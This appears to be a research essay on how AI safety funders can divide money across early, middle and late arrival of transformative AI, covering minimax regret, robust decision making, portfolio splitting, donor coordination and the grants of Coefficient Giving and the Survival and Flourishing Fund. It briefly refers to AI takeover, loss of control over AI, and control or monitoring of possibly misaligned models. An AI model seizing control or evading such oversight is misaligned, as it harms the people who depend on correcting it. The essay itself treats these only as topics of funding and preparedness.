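The minimax regret rule, which favours R, goes back to Savage's *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). It selects the plan whose largest regret is smallest. A plan's regret in a scenario is the gap between its payoff and that of the best available plan in that scenario. If AI arrives late, for example, S yields 1 and L yields 9, so the regret of S is 8.

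Maximin, a simpler rule, picks the plan with the highest minimum payoff. It also favours R here, but *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a survey of models that combine the economy and the climate, says maximin's results are often too conservative. For example, a plan worth 4.1 on every date would beat R under maximin, even though it is clearly worse than R for early and middle arrival.

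Robust decision making instead means checking whether a plan does well enough across many scenarios. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) set out the method for RAND in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. They designed it for deep uncertainty, in which people can list plausible futures but cannot reliably say how likely each one is. They compare it to what the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, which means accepting an option that meets a set standard instead of searching for the best one. If the funder wants at least 4 units of good whatever the date, only R qualifies.

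Analysts generate a large and varied set of futures. They include some that look implausible, because leaving out an important future does more damage than including an impossible one. A computer then searches the set for futures in which a strategy fails, and the analysts revise the strategy and search again.

In an early application described by Mogensen and Thorstad, Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for clean technology and a combination of the two across 1,611 sets of assumptions. They mapped the conditions that favoured each policy. The combination did best when severe climate damage and certain departures from standard economic assumptions were both at least moderately likely.

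A funder can draw the same kind of map for arrival dates. The table below shows how the expected values change with the chance of early arrival when the chance of middle arrival is fixed at 40%.

| Chance of early arrival | S | L | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.1 | 6.1 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 4.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| 30% | 4.9 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| 40% | 5.8 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| 50% | 6.7 | 2.5 | 4.9 |

R comes second in every row, and it has the highest expected value only when the chance of early arrival is between 26% and 27.5%. But its expected value barely changes from the top row to the bottom, while that of S more than doubles.

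### Can the funder trust its probabilities?

The main argument for R is that nobody knows which row is right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. The median was 2116 for the full automation of labour, which sounds similar but also requires employers to adopt the machines. Even with one definition, the answers differed by 10 to 15 years depending on how the question was worded.

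Sarma and colleagues also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated. If twenty funders each chose S after reading the same forecasts, their mistakes would not cancel out. The researchers recommend planning as defence ministries do, by preparing for plausible and serious scenarios without first agreeing on how likely they are.

Preparing for the most likely scenario has failed before. An influenza pandemic topped the UK government's list of risks from 2008 to 2020, according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026). The resulting plans did not account for a disease that people without symptoms could spread, such as COVID-19.

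A defender of expected value can accept all of this and still choose S. If the funder considers the five rows equally likely, their average is 4.9 for S, 4.3 for L and 4.7 for R, the same as in the 30% row. Being unsure of a probability doesn't change the ranking if the funder can average over the probabilities it considers possible. Correlated errors are a good reason to trust a consensus less, but the funder can account for them by adjusting the probabilities before calculating expected value.

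So the argument for robustness needs the stronger premise that the evidence does not justify even a rough weighting of the rows. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a possible defense: perhaps no single set of probabilities is correct, so it makes no sense to ask how likely each row is to be correct, and there is nothing to average. They are not sure how many people this will persuade. They also think it is harder to defend a rule that counts the scenarios in which a plan does well, because exactly one scenario will come true, and counting them equally looks like assigning them equal probabilities.

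The stronger premise seems too strong for arrival dates. Forecasters disagree widely, but few would refuse to say whether transformative AI is more likely to arrive in the next ten years or in the 2090s, and a funder with even that much information should use it.

### Problems with regret

Minimax regret does not depend on how likely each scenario is. If the chance of early arrival rose to 90%, with 9% for middle and 1% for late, the expected value would be 9.4 for S and 5.0 for R. The regrets would be the same as before, so the rule would still select R, even though its expected value would be almost 50% lower than that of S.

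The result also depends on which scenarios the funder lists. If the funder leaves out late arrival, the largest regret of S falls from 8 to 1 and S wins. If the funder adds arrival after 2100, with payoffs of 0 for S, 12 for L and 1 for R, the largest regrets become 12, 10 and 11, and L wins however unlikely the new scenario is. Under expected value, giving that scenario a 1% chance would leave the ranking unchanged.

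Scenario lists can be badly skewed. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of the 15 scenarios the US government once used to plan for national emergencies involved terrorism, which biased the resulting list of needed capabilities. A funder whose staff all expect AI within five years could easily write ten detailed scenarios for 2028 and one vague scenario for 2045. Minimax regret would still take full account of the 2045 scenario, but a rule that scores plans by how many scenarios they handle well would mostly measure their performance in 2028.

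Adding a plan can also cause trouble by changing how the existing plans rank. Suppose someone proposes plan T, an all-out emergency effort worth 14 if AI arrives early and nothing otherwise. If AI arrives early, the regret is now 4 for S and 9 for R, because T would have done better than both. Each plan's largest regret is now 8 for S, 14 for L, 9 for R and 9 for T. S now ranks above R, although neither plan has changed and the funder isn't going to choose T.

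Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to a spoiler candidate who changes the result of an election without winning it. They prefer a fixed standard, such as at least 4 units on every date, which R meets whether or not T is available. They think a fixed standard also suits catastrophes better. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the Earth uninhabitable and no policy could have prevented it, every policy would have zero regret, even though the outcome would be a catastrophe.

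However, the robust plan can be the worse choice when success requires a fixed amount of work, because a plan that is fairly good on every date is attractive only if partial progress is worth something. Suppose preventing an AI takeover takes 8 units of work and anything less fails. R then fails on every date, while S succeeds if AI arrives early and L succeeds if it arrives late, so S and L each have a 30% chance of success.

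Savage knew that minimax regret had faults. According to the RAND book, he recommended it as a rule of thumb for people who have only a vague idea of the probabilities, when everyone is sure that at least one plan's largest possible loss is acceptably small. R barely meets that condition, since it would achieve only half of what S could if AI arrived early.

There is also little evidence on whether robust decision making leads to better long-run results than the alternatives. People use it for policies whose effects take decades to appear, so, as Mogensen and Thorstad note, nobody has yet been able to check.

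### Specialised bets or one all-purpose plan?

So far the funder has had to choose a single plan. If it can split its money equally between S and L, and returns are linear, the payoffs are 5, 4 and 5. The expected value is 4.6 and the largest regret is 5, so the split is about as good as R. Giving five-ninths to S and four-ninths to L lowers the largest regret to 4.4, below R's, though the expected value is still slightly lower.

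*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes a more general result from Manski (2009). A planner must assign people to one of two treatments without knowing which is better. Minimax regret favours dividing people between the treatments if the planner can. Dividing them guarantees that some people get the worse treatment, but it avoids the risk that everyone does. Maximin still assigns everyone to one treatment.

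Diminishing returns make splitting the budget much more attractive. Suppose each plan's value is proportional to the square root of the money spent on it, so that half the budget yields about 71% of the full payoff. An equal split between S and L then gives payoffs of about 7.1, 5.7 and 7.1 on the three dates. Its expected value is 6.5, compared with 4.9 from putting everything into S, and it beats R on every date.

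A set of specialised plans can therefore do better than one plan meant to suit every date. In his article comparing "soon" and "later", Cotton-Barratt suggested that AI safety might need a portfolio of separate efforts for this kind of reason. If AI comes soon, he thought, researchers should work directly on solutions and may have to assume a particular kind of AI, so that they solve at least some cases. If it comes later, they have time for a more comprehensive approach. A single project that tried both approaches might not do either well.

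The example is somewhat unfair to R. Under square-root returns, a funder gains from dividing its money among any plans whose benefits add up, including R. Splitting the money equally among S, L and R gives about 8.7, 7.5 and 8.1, which beats the half-and-half split on every date. Robust work can therefore belong in the same portfolio as the specialised bets. And if R already consists of ten separate projects, it may already have most of the benefit of spreading money, so comparing it with S and L as if it were one project would be misleading.

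A single all-purpose plan could be the better choice if the specialised plans don't work at half their size, for instance because S is a testing facility that needs the whole budget. It could also be better if it loses very little by compromising. If R were worth 9, 5 and 8, it would have an expected value of 7.1 and beat the half-and-half split.

### When the rules agree

All the rules agree when one option is better on every date, as the half-and-half split is better than R under square-root returns. They can also agree when no option is best on every date. For example, if the chance of early arrival fell to 27%, R would have both the highest expected value and the smallest maximum regret.

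In a small pilot study of government preparations for AI crises, Mengesha and colleagues tested how often different rules agree. They rated 13 capabilities against scenarios involving loss of control over AI, extreme concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. They ranked the capabilities by several standards, such as whether a capability helps without serious side effects or has no substitute.

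Most of the standards ranked the capabilities in nearly the same order, with mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top. The exception was a standard that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright. Mobilising institutions met it in 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use met it in 32%, the highest share. The study covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities on its list, with at most two ratings for each, so the ranking means little. But the results suggest that governments may be able to start some preparations before they settle how much risk to accept.

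When the rules disagree, it helps to compare how much expected value each choice would give up. In the original example, choosing R over S loses 0.2 units, or about 4%. S no longer leads if the chance of early arrival is 27% instead of 30%, and no forecaster can estimate it that precisely. A funder that cannot split its money therefore gives up very little by choosing R. If the funder put the chance of early arrival at 50%, choosing R would lose 1.8 units, more than a quarter of the expected value of S, and a dislike of regret would be a poor reason to give up that much.

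## Who should specialise in which arrival dates?

A field can prepare for every arrival date even if almost everyone in it prepares for only one. Campos expected AI fairly soon but still wanted funders to hedge, for example by supporting AI safety work in China. He thought planning for a whole distribution of dates was too demanding for individuals and even organisations, so they should each pick a year and aim to solve their part of the problem by then.

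In a talk on AI strategy, Cotton-Barratt (2017) also advised most projects to have one main scenario in mind. People who look only for work that is good on any date may miss the best opportunities, because they notice some of these only when they picture a particular situation. For instance, someone who imagines AI arriving within a few years might ask people already in influential positions what help they need. Cotton-Barratt wanted the community as a whole to hold the portfolio, with each member asking how the community's actual effort differs from the ideal and which gaps they are well placed to fill.

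### A researcher and a student

Suppose that in one year a researcher at an AI company can produce 8 units of work for early arrival or 4 for late arrival. A student can produce 1 unit for early arrival or 3 for late arrival.

| Division of time | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Both split their time equally | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Student all late, researcher one-fifth late | 6.4 | 3.8 |
| Student all late, researcher all early | 8 | 3 |

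The second division beats the first on both counts, even though the researcher is better than the student at everything. For each unit of late work, the researcher gives up 2 units of early work, while the student gives up only a third of a unit. The student therefore has a comparative advantage in late work. The researcher should do late work only if the field needs more than the 3 units the student can supply.

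If returns are linear, she should help with late work only if a unit of it is worth more than twice as much as a unit of early work. The student should switch to early work only if it is worth more than three times as much as late work. So anyone who gives early arrival between a third and three-quarters of the total weight should prefer the third division. This supports Delaney's claim that people with identical forecasts should still specialise in different dates. It also means two people with quite different forecasts can agree about who should do what.

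If returns are logarithmic, both dates have equal weight and nobody else is working on either, the researcher should spend an eighth of her time on late arrival. The totals are then 7 for early arrival and 3.5 for late arrival, which is over 50% more early work than under the equal split and the same amount of late work. This assumes that an eighth of her time yields an eighth of her output. If switching between projects wastes much of that time, she should probably work only on early arrival.

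### What this means for particular jobs

Delaney advises people at leading AI companies and in key government roles to focus on very early arrival, and high-school students to focus on later dates. Influence from a company or government job may not last. A company can lose its lead, and an American political appointee may be out of office in January 2029. Cotton-Barratt expects people's leverage to vary more for early arrival than for late arrival. A few people can do a lot about early arrival, while many others may have no meaningful way to help even if they take the possibility seriously.

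Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) argues that many people, especially at leading AI companies, could have more impact by starting their own projects. But a founder who leaves such a company gives up access that is useful now, and may need a year or two to build a team. Leaving therefore makes more sense for people preparing for middle arrival than for those preparing for arrival in 2027.

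For students, much depends on how much they can increase their later influence. Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, thinks people can gain roughly ten times as much leverage by investing in their skills, or by building organisations and movements. He says this can easily make up for the chance of being too late. On the weights Levin gives in Multiplier, two years of study would have to double a person's yearly impact to break even. Two years would also break even with a one in nine chance of multiplying that impact by ten, if they otherwise made no difference to it. Those odds seem achievable for someone with a serious plan to start a research field, but not for most people taking another degree.

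In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Todd said that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline, because a new graduate and a senior official have very different leverage. He also argued, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, that people still have time to invest in their position on all but the shortest timelines. Both interviews came before the November forecasts. If two-thirds of Levin's weight up to 2036 fell before 2029, instead of half, the riskier investment would need a two in nine chance of success.

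Personal fit can matter more than any of this. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* advises students that finding the right path can easily make a bigger difference than matching it to a median forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. *Planning 80000 hours at the plausible end of the world* is by a student who speaks Chinese, which could help with international coordination, but who has little evidence of other strengths. Since Delaney expects Chinese policy to matter more if AI comes later, this student may do best to prepare for middle or late arrival, even while expecting AI soon.

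Some policy work outside the US is urgent, though. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, has paid for polling and press work to defend Britain's AI safety infrastructure while it is politically vulnerable. It reasons that rebuilding it later would cost far more than defending it now. A British group can therefore have urgent work even if its work would matter most if transformative AI arrives late.

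Donors differ mainly in size and in when their money becomes available. A small donor can usually give everything to the most underfunded period, whereas a large foundation has to spread its money. Coefficient Giving, for example, has one team focused on early arrival and others that hedge.

In their Forethought note, MacAskill and Taylor advise funders to focus on scenarios closer to 2035, but this applies less to a donor with $1 million, who could more easily spend it well before AI arrives. *We need unhobbled donors* argues that existing donors should give now because new ones may not be ready in time if AI arrives early. Many new donors may be coming, and Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* predicts that Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation will be the main channels for their money. Today's donors therefore have a comparative advantage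 in funding work for early arrival, but they may also have to start the slow projects that later money cannot speed up.

### How funders get in each other's way

Funders can end up specialising without agreeing to. Suppose two funders have 50 units each, returns are logarithmic, and AI can arrive only early or late. The first gives early arrival 55% of the weight, so it wants 55 of the 100 units to go there and 45 to late arrival. If the second already spends its 50 on late arrival, the first should spend all of its own on early arrival. The second gives early arrival only 45% of the weight, so it wants 45 units there. Since the first already spends 50 on early arrival, the second should spend everything on late arrival. The field's spending is then split evenly between the two dates, although each funder prepares for only one.

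Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, finds a similar pattern among funders who differ in patience. In the simplest cases, more patient funders spend nothing at first and less patient ones spend nothing later.

The two funders reach this result because each can see what the other is doing and has its own view of the dates. In practice, many people borrow their forecasts. Levin says he basically defers to Greenblatt on AI capabilities, which is reasonable for one person. But suppose ten funders publish their estimates of the chance of early arrival. Eight say 60% because they follow the same forecaster, and two say 30% and 20% based on their own work. The average is 53%, but counting each independent estimate once gives 37%. Cotton-Barratt asks people to give the real source of a belief, even if it is only a blog post by someone they consider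 very smart.

Funders can also all fill the same gap. In the earlier example with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a funder with 5 units should give them all to middle arrival. If ten such funders decide at the same time, they put 50 units there, far more than the ideal 25. The table compares this with each funder splitting its own grants in proportion to the weights, first in that field and then in a more lopsided one. The percentages show how much of the best possible gain the funders achieve together.

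| Others' effort (early, middle, late) | Each divides its own grants by the weights | Each fills the gaps it sees |
|---|---|---|
| 60, 20, 20 | 97% | 86% |
| 90, 5, 5 | 84% | 97% |

Balancing their own grants works well for funders if the field is fairly balanced. In the lopsided field it wastes money, because half of the new funding goes to work on early arrival, which already has more than its share. Ten funders who compared plans before deciding could achieve the full gain in either case.

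One funder's grant can also displace another's. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"* gives the example of two donors who would each fully fund the same charity. If either learns that the other is about to give, they can spend their own money elsewhere, so both have a reason to hide their plans and wait. *Philanthropic coordination* describes how this can leave a charity with nothing, because each donor expects the other to fund their shared favourite and gives to a second choice instead.

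Other funders can undo a donor's attempt to hedge by cutting their own grants in response. Suppose a donor who thinks the field neglects late arrival gives $1 million to a research community in China. A foundation had planned to cover the community's whole budget, so it cuts its grant by $1 million and spends the savings as usual, with 10% going to late arrival. The donor has increased funding for late arrival by only $100,000. The risk is greatest when one funder is very large. According to estimates in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, more than twice as much as the other listed funders combined.

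### How much of a gap should a large funder fill?

A large funder can reduce displacement by limiting how much of a project's budget it covers. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali* (2016), the economist Ali discusses several policies. Suppose a late-arrival project needs $10 million and small donors give $2 million:

| Foundation's policy | Foundation gives | Project receives | Effect of another $1 million from small donors |
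|---|---|---|---|
| Fill whatever gap remains | $8 million | $10 million | None |
| Give half the budget and stop | $5 million | $7 million | $1 million more |
| Give half, then half of what is still missing | $6.5 million | $8.5 million | $0.5 million more |

Ali thought giving a fixed share was defensible because it leaves small donors a clear target without requiring talks with each of them. But it can leave good projects short of money. *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* objects that giving a fixed share treats other donors as opponents before they have done anything wrong. It also notes the difference in size between GiveWell's other donors and Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of Coefficient Giving's money. Half may be too small a share for a funder that large.

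Paying a fixed share of a funding gap does not completely prevent displacement either. Reflective Disequilibrium's *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) points out that an unfilled gap may carry over to the next year. If it does, an extra $1 million from small donors this year would shrink next year's gap by $1 million, and a foundation that pays half would give $500,000 less. Slow projects for late arrival are especially exposed to this displacement because they need money every year.

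### Sharing plans and dividing the work

Funders can avoid some of these problems by publishing their plans before others decide. In 2014 GiveWell and Good Ventures agreed to announce Good Ventures' grants before the main giving season. GiveWell planned to tell donors when a charity was about to receive as much as it could use well, but chose not to post running totals, which would have encouraged donors to offset each other's gifts. An AI safety funder could announce at the start of the year how much it intends to spend on preparing for each arrival period, and whose forecasts it used.

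Openness works only if funders don't punish it. That same year, a donor told GiveWell about a planned gift of $1 million to a charity. GiveWell thought the charity should receive $6.3 million in total, but the donor wanted it to receive more. The total would have stayed at $6.3 million if GiveWell had counted the gift towards its target, and would have been $7.3 million if the donor had kept quiet until the end of the season. GiveWell set the target halfway between, at $6.8 million, so that donors would still have a reason to share their plans. Two funders who disagree about the budget for a late-arrival project could also split the difference.

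Funders could also agree to specialise. In a comment on the GiveWell post, Michelle Hutchinson suggested that Alice could fund the whole charity while Bob gave to the next-best option they had chosen together. One AI safety funder might likewise take on emergency work and another a training institute, so neither would have to investigate both. If one partner changed its mind, a whole arrival period would lose its funding, so the agreement should require plenty of notice.

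The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) builds some coordination into its process. Its recommenders estimate the value of giving each applicant more money, and an algorithm lets them take turns allocating funds. In late 2023 it also used the results of another programme, Lightspeed Grants, to avoid overfunding applicants to both. The process favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everyone finds acceptable. Only if the fund has recruited a recommender who expects late arrival, therefore, can that person get a slow project funded without persuading the others.

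*Coordinating Charitable Donations* (Brandt, Greger and colleagues, 2023) presents a mechanism under which no group of donors has an incentive to redirect its money. It assumes that donors judge the overall result by whichever charity has received least, relative to the weight they give it. The mechanism might suit funders who mainly want to avoid leaving any arrival period without support. It would not suit funders who maximise expected value, because they would accept less support for late arrival in exchange for a large enough gain for early arrival.

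### Do specialists come to believe in their date?

A person who spends years preparing for 2028 may become too confident that AI will arrive by then, and give funders bad advice. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) tested for a similar effect by surveying 473 debaters from 58 countries at four competitions that assigned sides at random. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters were more likely to believe factual statements that helped their side, and more confident that teams arguing the same side in other rooms would win. Both effects were about a quarter of a standard deviation and persisted after an hour of debate. The study found no clear evidence that raising the rewards for accuracy tenfold reduced them.

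The debaters also divided money between a neutral charity and one connected to the motion, which is closer to what funders do, and their choices showed only weak evidence of bias. AI safety specialists spend years on their subject instead of minutes, so the effect on them could be larger, but many of them chose a date because they already believed in it. People preparing for 2028 will also know by 2029 whether they were right, whereas those preparing for 2045 could be wrong for much longer before they find out.

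The debaters' bias came partly from putting more effort into arguments for their own side. A funder could therefore ask its early-arrival team to write the best case for late arrival, and let people who run neither programme divide the budget. It should also be wary of averaging its staff's forecasts, because if it employs ten specialists in early arrival and two in late arrival, the average will partly reflect its hiring.

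## How have funders divided money between early and late arrival?

None of the main private funders of AI safety appears to publish what share of its grants goes to work aimed at early, middle or late arrival. They publish statements about arrival dates, descriptions of their teams and lists of grants, but it is hard to work out the shares from these. A funder may believe that transformative AI is coming soon, set up a team to prepare for it, and still spend most of its money on groups that would be just as useful if it arrived in 2045.

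### What Coefficient Giving says about dates

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest of these funders. Emily Oehlsen, who leads its grantmaking on AI safety and biosecurity, writes in its September 2026 update that transformative AI may arrive within the next few years. Her forecast has moved earlier, partly because of the revenue growth of the leading AI companies and her daily use of AI. She is uncertain about this, and thinks most of the organisation's work is worth doing even if transformative AI arrives late.

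Oehlsen's statement suggests that Coefficient Giving avoids work that would have no value if AI arrives late. It is little evidence of how much weight late arrival gets when two good projects compete for the same money. For example, a project that does 10 units of good if AI arrives early and 3 if it arrives late is worth doing in both cases, but a funder who was sure of late arrival could probably find something better.

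Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, was more explicit about hedging in his *2025 Letter from the CEO*, published in March 2026. He described an approach that diversifies the organisation's funding and supports work that seems good across many different futures. This was partly because Coefficient Giving has no single theory of how to make AI go well, so the diversification covers different strategies as well as different arrival dates. Berger also admitted that he had begun each of the last few years half expecting AI progress to slow down, and that people with short timelines had predicted events much better than he had.

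Coefficient Giving came closest to naming dates in a June job advertisement, *Research Officer / Senior Researcher / Research Director (GCR)*. There it called transformative AI plausible within one to four years, a range that ends slightly after the early period. It considered short timelines "plausibly likely enough to act on" but gave no probability for them.

The advertisement gives three reasons for building a team around early arrival. The evidence has shifted towards it, much of the work is robust to the arrival date, and if AI comes soon, being unprepared would probably be much worse than being prepared. The third reason considers only what happens if AI arrives early, and leaves out what the same people could have achieved for late arrival. That omission hardly matters for one small team, but it makes the argument a poor reason to move the whole organisation.

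### One team for early arrival

The special team, Short Timelines Special Projects, first appears in Coefficient Giving's *Senior Generalist Roles on our Global Catastrophic Risks Team*, a November 2025 advertisement. The team was to work on projects that would be useful if AI arrived before most of the people who matter had understood how fast it was improving. Its leader, Claire Zabel, came from capacity building, one of the slowest parts of the organisation's portfolio. She ran the capacity-building team from 2018 to 2024, according to Coefficient Giving's *Claire Zabel*.

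By spring 2026 the team's remit had become extremely broad. According to Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, its job is to find and use every opportunity for money to help if AI arrives soon. It takes on new projects that other teams do not cover well enough. Besides making grants, staff may do research, recruit founders, connect people who should be talking to each other, or work with for-profit companies.

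In its June advertisement, Coefficient Giving wanted researchers to look for projects that could each use tens of billions of dollars, and to study how nonprofits could get access to computing power before or during an intelligence explosion. Others would study physical technologies that AI might suddenly make possible, such as self-replicating machines, and what might delay them, such as a shortage of rare metals.

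This directly tests MacAskill and Taylor's doubt that funders could spend such sums well if AI research became automated by the end of 2027. Zabel's researchers would remove much of that doubt if they found several projects of that size, and strengthen it if they found none after a serious search.

### The teams that hedge

The Coefficient Giving update says that the funder's other AI teams, which cover governance and policy, technical safety, and capacity building, "hedge across different possible timelines". Some of their plans do look slow to produce results. In the spring, the governance team was hiring a China specialist to support Chinese contributions to AI safety and cooperation with the West, and the capacity-building team was still paying to attract and train new people.

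Organising a team by theme does not guarantee that it spreads its effort across arrival dates. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads the governance team, wrote in Muehlhauser (2026), *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, that shorter timelines had led the AI teams to spend less of their time on unsolicited proposals and more on finding gaps and recruiting founders to fill them. The projects he wanted included a credible scorecard of AI companies, more specialised auditors, and better technology for monitoring the reasoning that models write down before they answer. His team had to close an open call for proposals to make the change.

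The prospect of early arrival therefore influences both the teams that officially hedge and the one that doesn't. Closing an open call may also have made the portfolio less varied. A team that works from its own list of gaps will find founders for the projects it has thought of, and if its staff are mostly thinking about arrival in 2028, outsiders have one less way to propose an unexpected idea suited to arrival in 2045.

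### What Coefficient Giving paid for

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. In March 2026, Berger had warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because the organisation would put longer-term growth first if it had to choose. He wanted some teams to create organisations that could use much more money in 2027 and 2028.

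The sixfold increase in two years may be only partly a bet on early arrival. The September update gives urgency as a reason, but Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's main source of money, also wants to give more quickly. Coefficient Giving also expects many new donors and wants organisations to be ready for them.

EA Funds, which runs several donation funds, points out that Coefficient Giving also raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommended global health charities, from $175 million to $1 billion. Coefficient Giving explained the increase mainly by its growing expectations of future giving. The possibility that AI may arrive in 2028 does not make malaria charities nearly six times as urgent, so some of the growth in AI grants would probably have happened even without shorter timelines.

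The mix of AI grants has changed too. Spending on technical safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving. If these figures use the same definitions as the wider totals, technical research grew from 27% to 45% of the total. Berger attributes the rise to better models, which made experiments more useful and left the field short of money and people rather than promising research questions. Experiments on current models are best suited to early arrival, so funding may have shifted toward that case without anyone choosing an arrival date to plan for.

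The September update describes four large AI grants and states a duration for two of them. Coefficient Giving does not assign its grants to periods, so the last column below is a rough judgement of when each grant might matter most.

| Grant | Amount | Stated duration | Likely to matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution, a new organisation for rigorous alignment research | $160 million | None | Middle arrival |
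| Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI that may be misaligned | More than $70 million | 2 years | Early arrival |
| Epoch AI, which measures and forecasts AI progress | $68 million | 3 years | Any date |
| An institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety | $10 million at first | None | Middle arrival |

Redwood's money would last until about autumn 2028 and Epoch's until about autumn 2029, both inside the early period. Those dates determine when Coefficient Giving has to decide again, and are not necessarily when it expects the work to be over. If transformative AI has not arrived by then, it can renew the grants, and a funder that is unsure about arrival dates has good reason to keep that choice open.

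MATS, the training programme for AI safety researchers, is a slow investment that grew out of ordinary grants. Coefficient Giving first gave $250,000 in 2019 to the student side project that became MATS. The first cohort had five fellows, and the programme had no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people, and reports that more than 80% of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security. A funder certain in 2019 that transformative AI would arrive by 2022 would have had little reason to make that grant.

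Berger uses MATS as an example of how early bets compound, but he chose it after seeing that it had succeeded. He begins the same passage with an old remark that people underestimate what they can do in five or ten years, and wonders in a footnote how true this will remain as AI speeds up.

The speed of a grant decision is also a poor guide to whether the grant is meant for early or late arrival. Coefficient Giving approved the first $10 million for the mathematics institute 12 days after first speaking with Jacob Tsimerman, the Fields Medal winner who is setting it up. But the institute's work will be fairly slow, because it needs time to recruit people and teach them the field. The quick approval is consistent with Oehlsen's view that money is worth more now than in two years because organisations need time to hire and plan.

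Nobody can work out the overall division from these four grants. They total about $308 million, less than a third of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit this year, and it chose them to show how ambitious its grantees had become.

### Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants for Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped build Skype. Tallinn's published priorities have included certifying data centres, speed limits on AI development, committees with the power to veto it, and a global off-switch. He wants governments to take these measures, none of which specifies a preferred arrival date. However, an effective speed limit would make AI arrive later. Part of his programme therefore aims to change the date rather than prepare for a particular one, and this has to happen soon if at all.

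For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20–40 million, most of it through a main round. Three themed rounds, on climate change, animal welfare, and human self-enhancement and empowerment, would each get about 10% of the total, or $2–4 million.

The self-enhancement round is the most relevant to late arrival. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reasons that AI could replace the human species, and that enhancing people, especially their intelligence, gives them another way to keep pace. The round supports technical research and philosophical work on how people should use the results. The announcement does not discuss when AI will arrive, but most of the benefits probably depend on late arrival. The fund expected to pay the grants by the end of March 2027. Even if a genetic technique were ready that year, the first children to benefit would not be adults until the mid-2040s.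 Methods that work on adults could be faster, though they would still need years of development and trials.

This may be the closest thing to a dedicated late-arrival budget at any of these funders, though the fund does not present it that way. But the planned amount is not a reliable guide to the final one. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to give $10–20 million in total, but its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* reports $34.3 million in recommendations. The evaluators for its freedom track had an expected budget of $2–4 million and recommended almost $14 million, while those for its fairness track recommended slightly less than the bottom of their range.

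The largest listed grant in 2025, about $2 million, went to the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that expects early arrival. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute received $1.6 million. Ovelle Bio, a reproductive biotechnology company whose work would probably take decades to affect how people handle AI, received $667,000, or about 2% of the total.

Which projects got money depended heavily on who evaluated them. Evaluators in the freedom track accounted for 97% of the money for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and none of the money for Ovelle Bio. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund also used a simulated evaluator, which averaged everyone's estimates. It directed about a tenth of the money, including almost three-quarters of the $919,000 that went to FAR AI, a technical research group. Averaging gives some help to projects that many evaluators like moderately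 and none strongly, so a slow project may get funded without a strong supporter. But if every evaluator expects transformative AI by 2029, the averaged estimates will reflect that too.

The fund describes almost all these grants as general support and gives no durations. A group with general support can change its plans when forecasts change, so each such grant is itself a modest hedge. Outsiders cannot tell from these descriptions how much of the money is meant for early or late arrival.

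Tallinn gives money through full rounds, which take six to eight months, and through "speculation grants", which are smaller advances that a trusted individual approves. Most applicants for a speculation grant get the money within a month of approval. About $6.2 million of the 2025 recommendations had already gone out as speculation grants. A six-month wait is a small part of a ten-year project but could be most of the time available for emergency work in 2027.

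### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund started in 2017 and made more than 820 grants, totaling just under $35 million. In 2026 its managers decided to close it. Their reasons were mostly practical, although the fund's name could make the closure look like a retreat from late arrival. Parikh (2026) explains in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that the managers had other valuable work to do, that many other funders now make similar grants, and that some of the grants he was most excited about caused legal difficulties for the charity that housed the fund.

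The managers are giving three-quarters of the remaining money, roughly $3.7 million in total, to existing applicants and longtermist projects, and one-quarter to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Both parts can support work for any arrival date, so the split is between two groups of grantmakers rather than between early and late arrival.

The successor fund has a narrower stated scope. EA Funds will use it mainly for technical safety and AI governance, including governance after very capable AI exists, and for work that supports them, such as forecasting. For now, it will support biosecurity and nuclear projects only if they involve AI. The old fund could support anything that mattered for the long-term future, though Parikh notes that in recent years it had mostly supported work on AI risk.

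EA Funds ties the urgency of the new fund to a possible increase in giving more than to the arrival of AI itself. It cites an estimate by the writer Nan Ransohoff that wealth from AI could add $37–100 billion a year to what people intend to give away. Ransohoff thinks the next 12 to 18 months will have a disproportionate effect on whether enough organisations exist in time to use the money.

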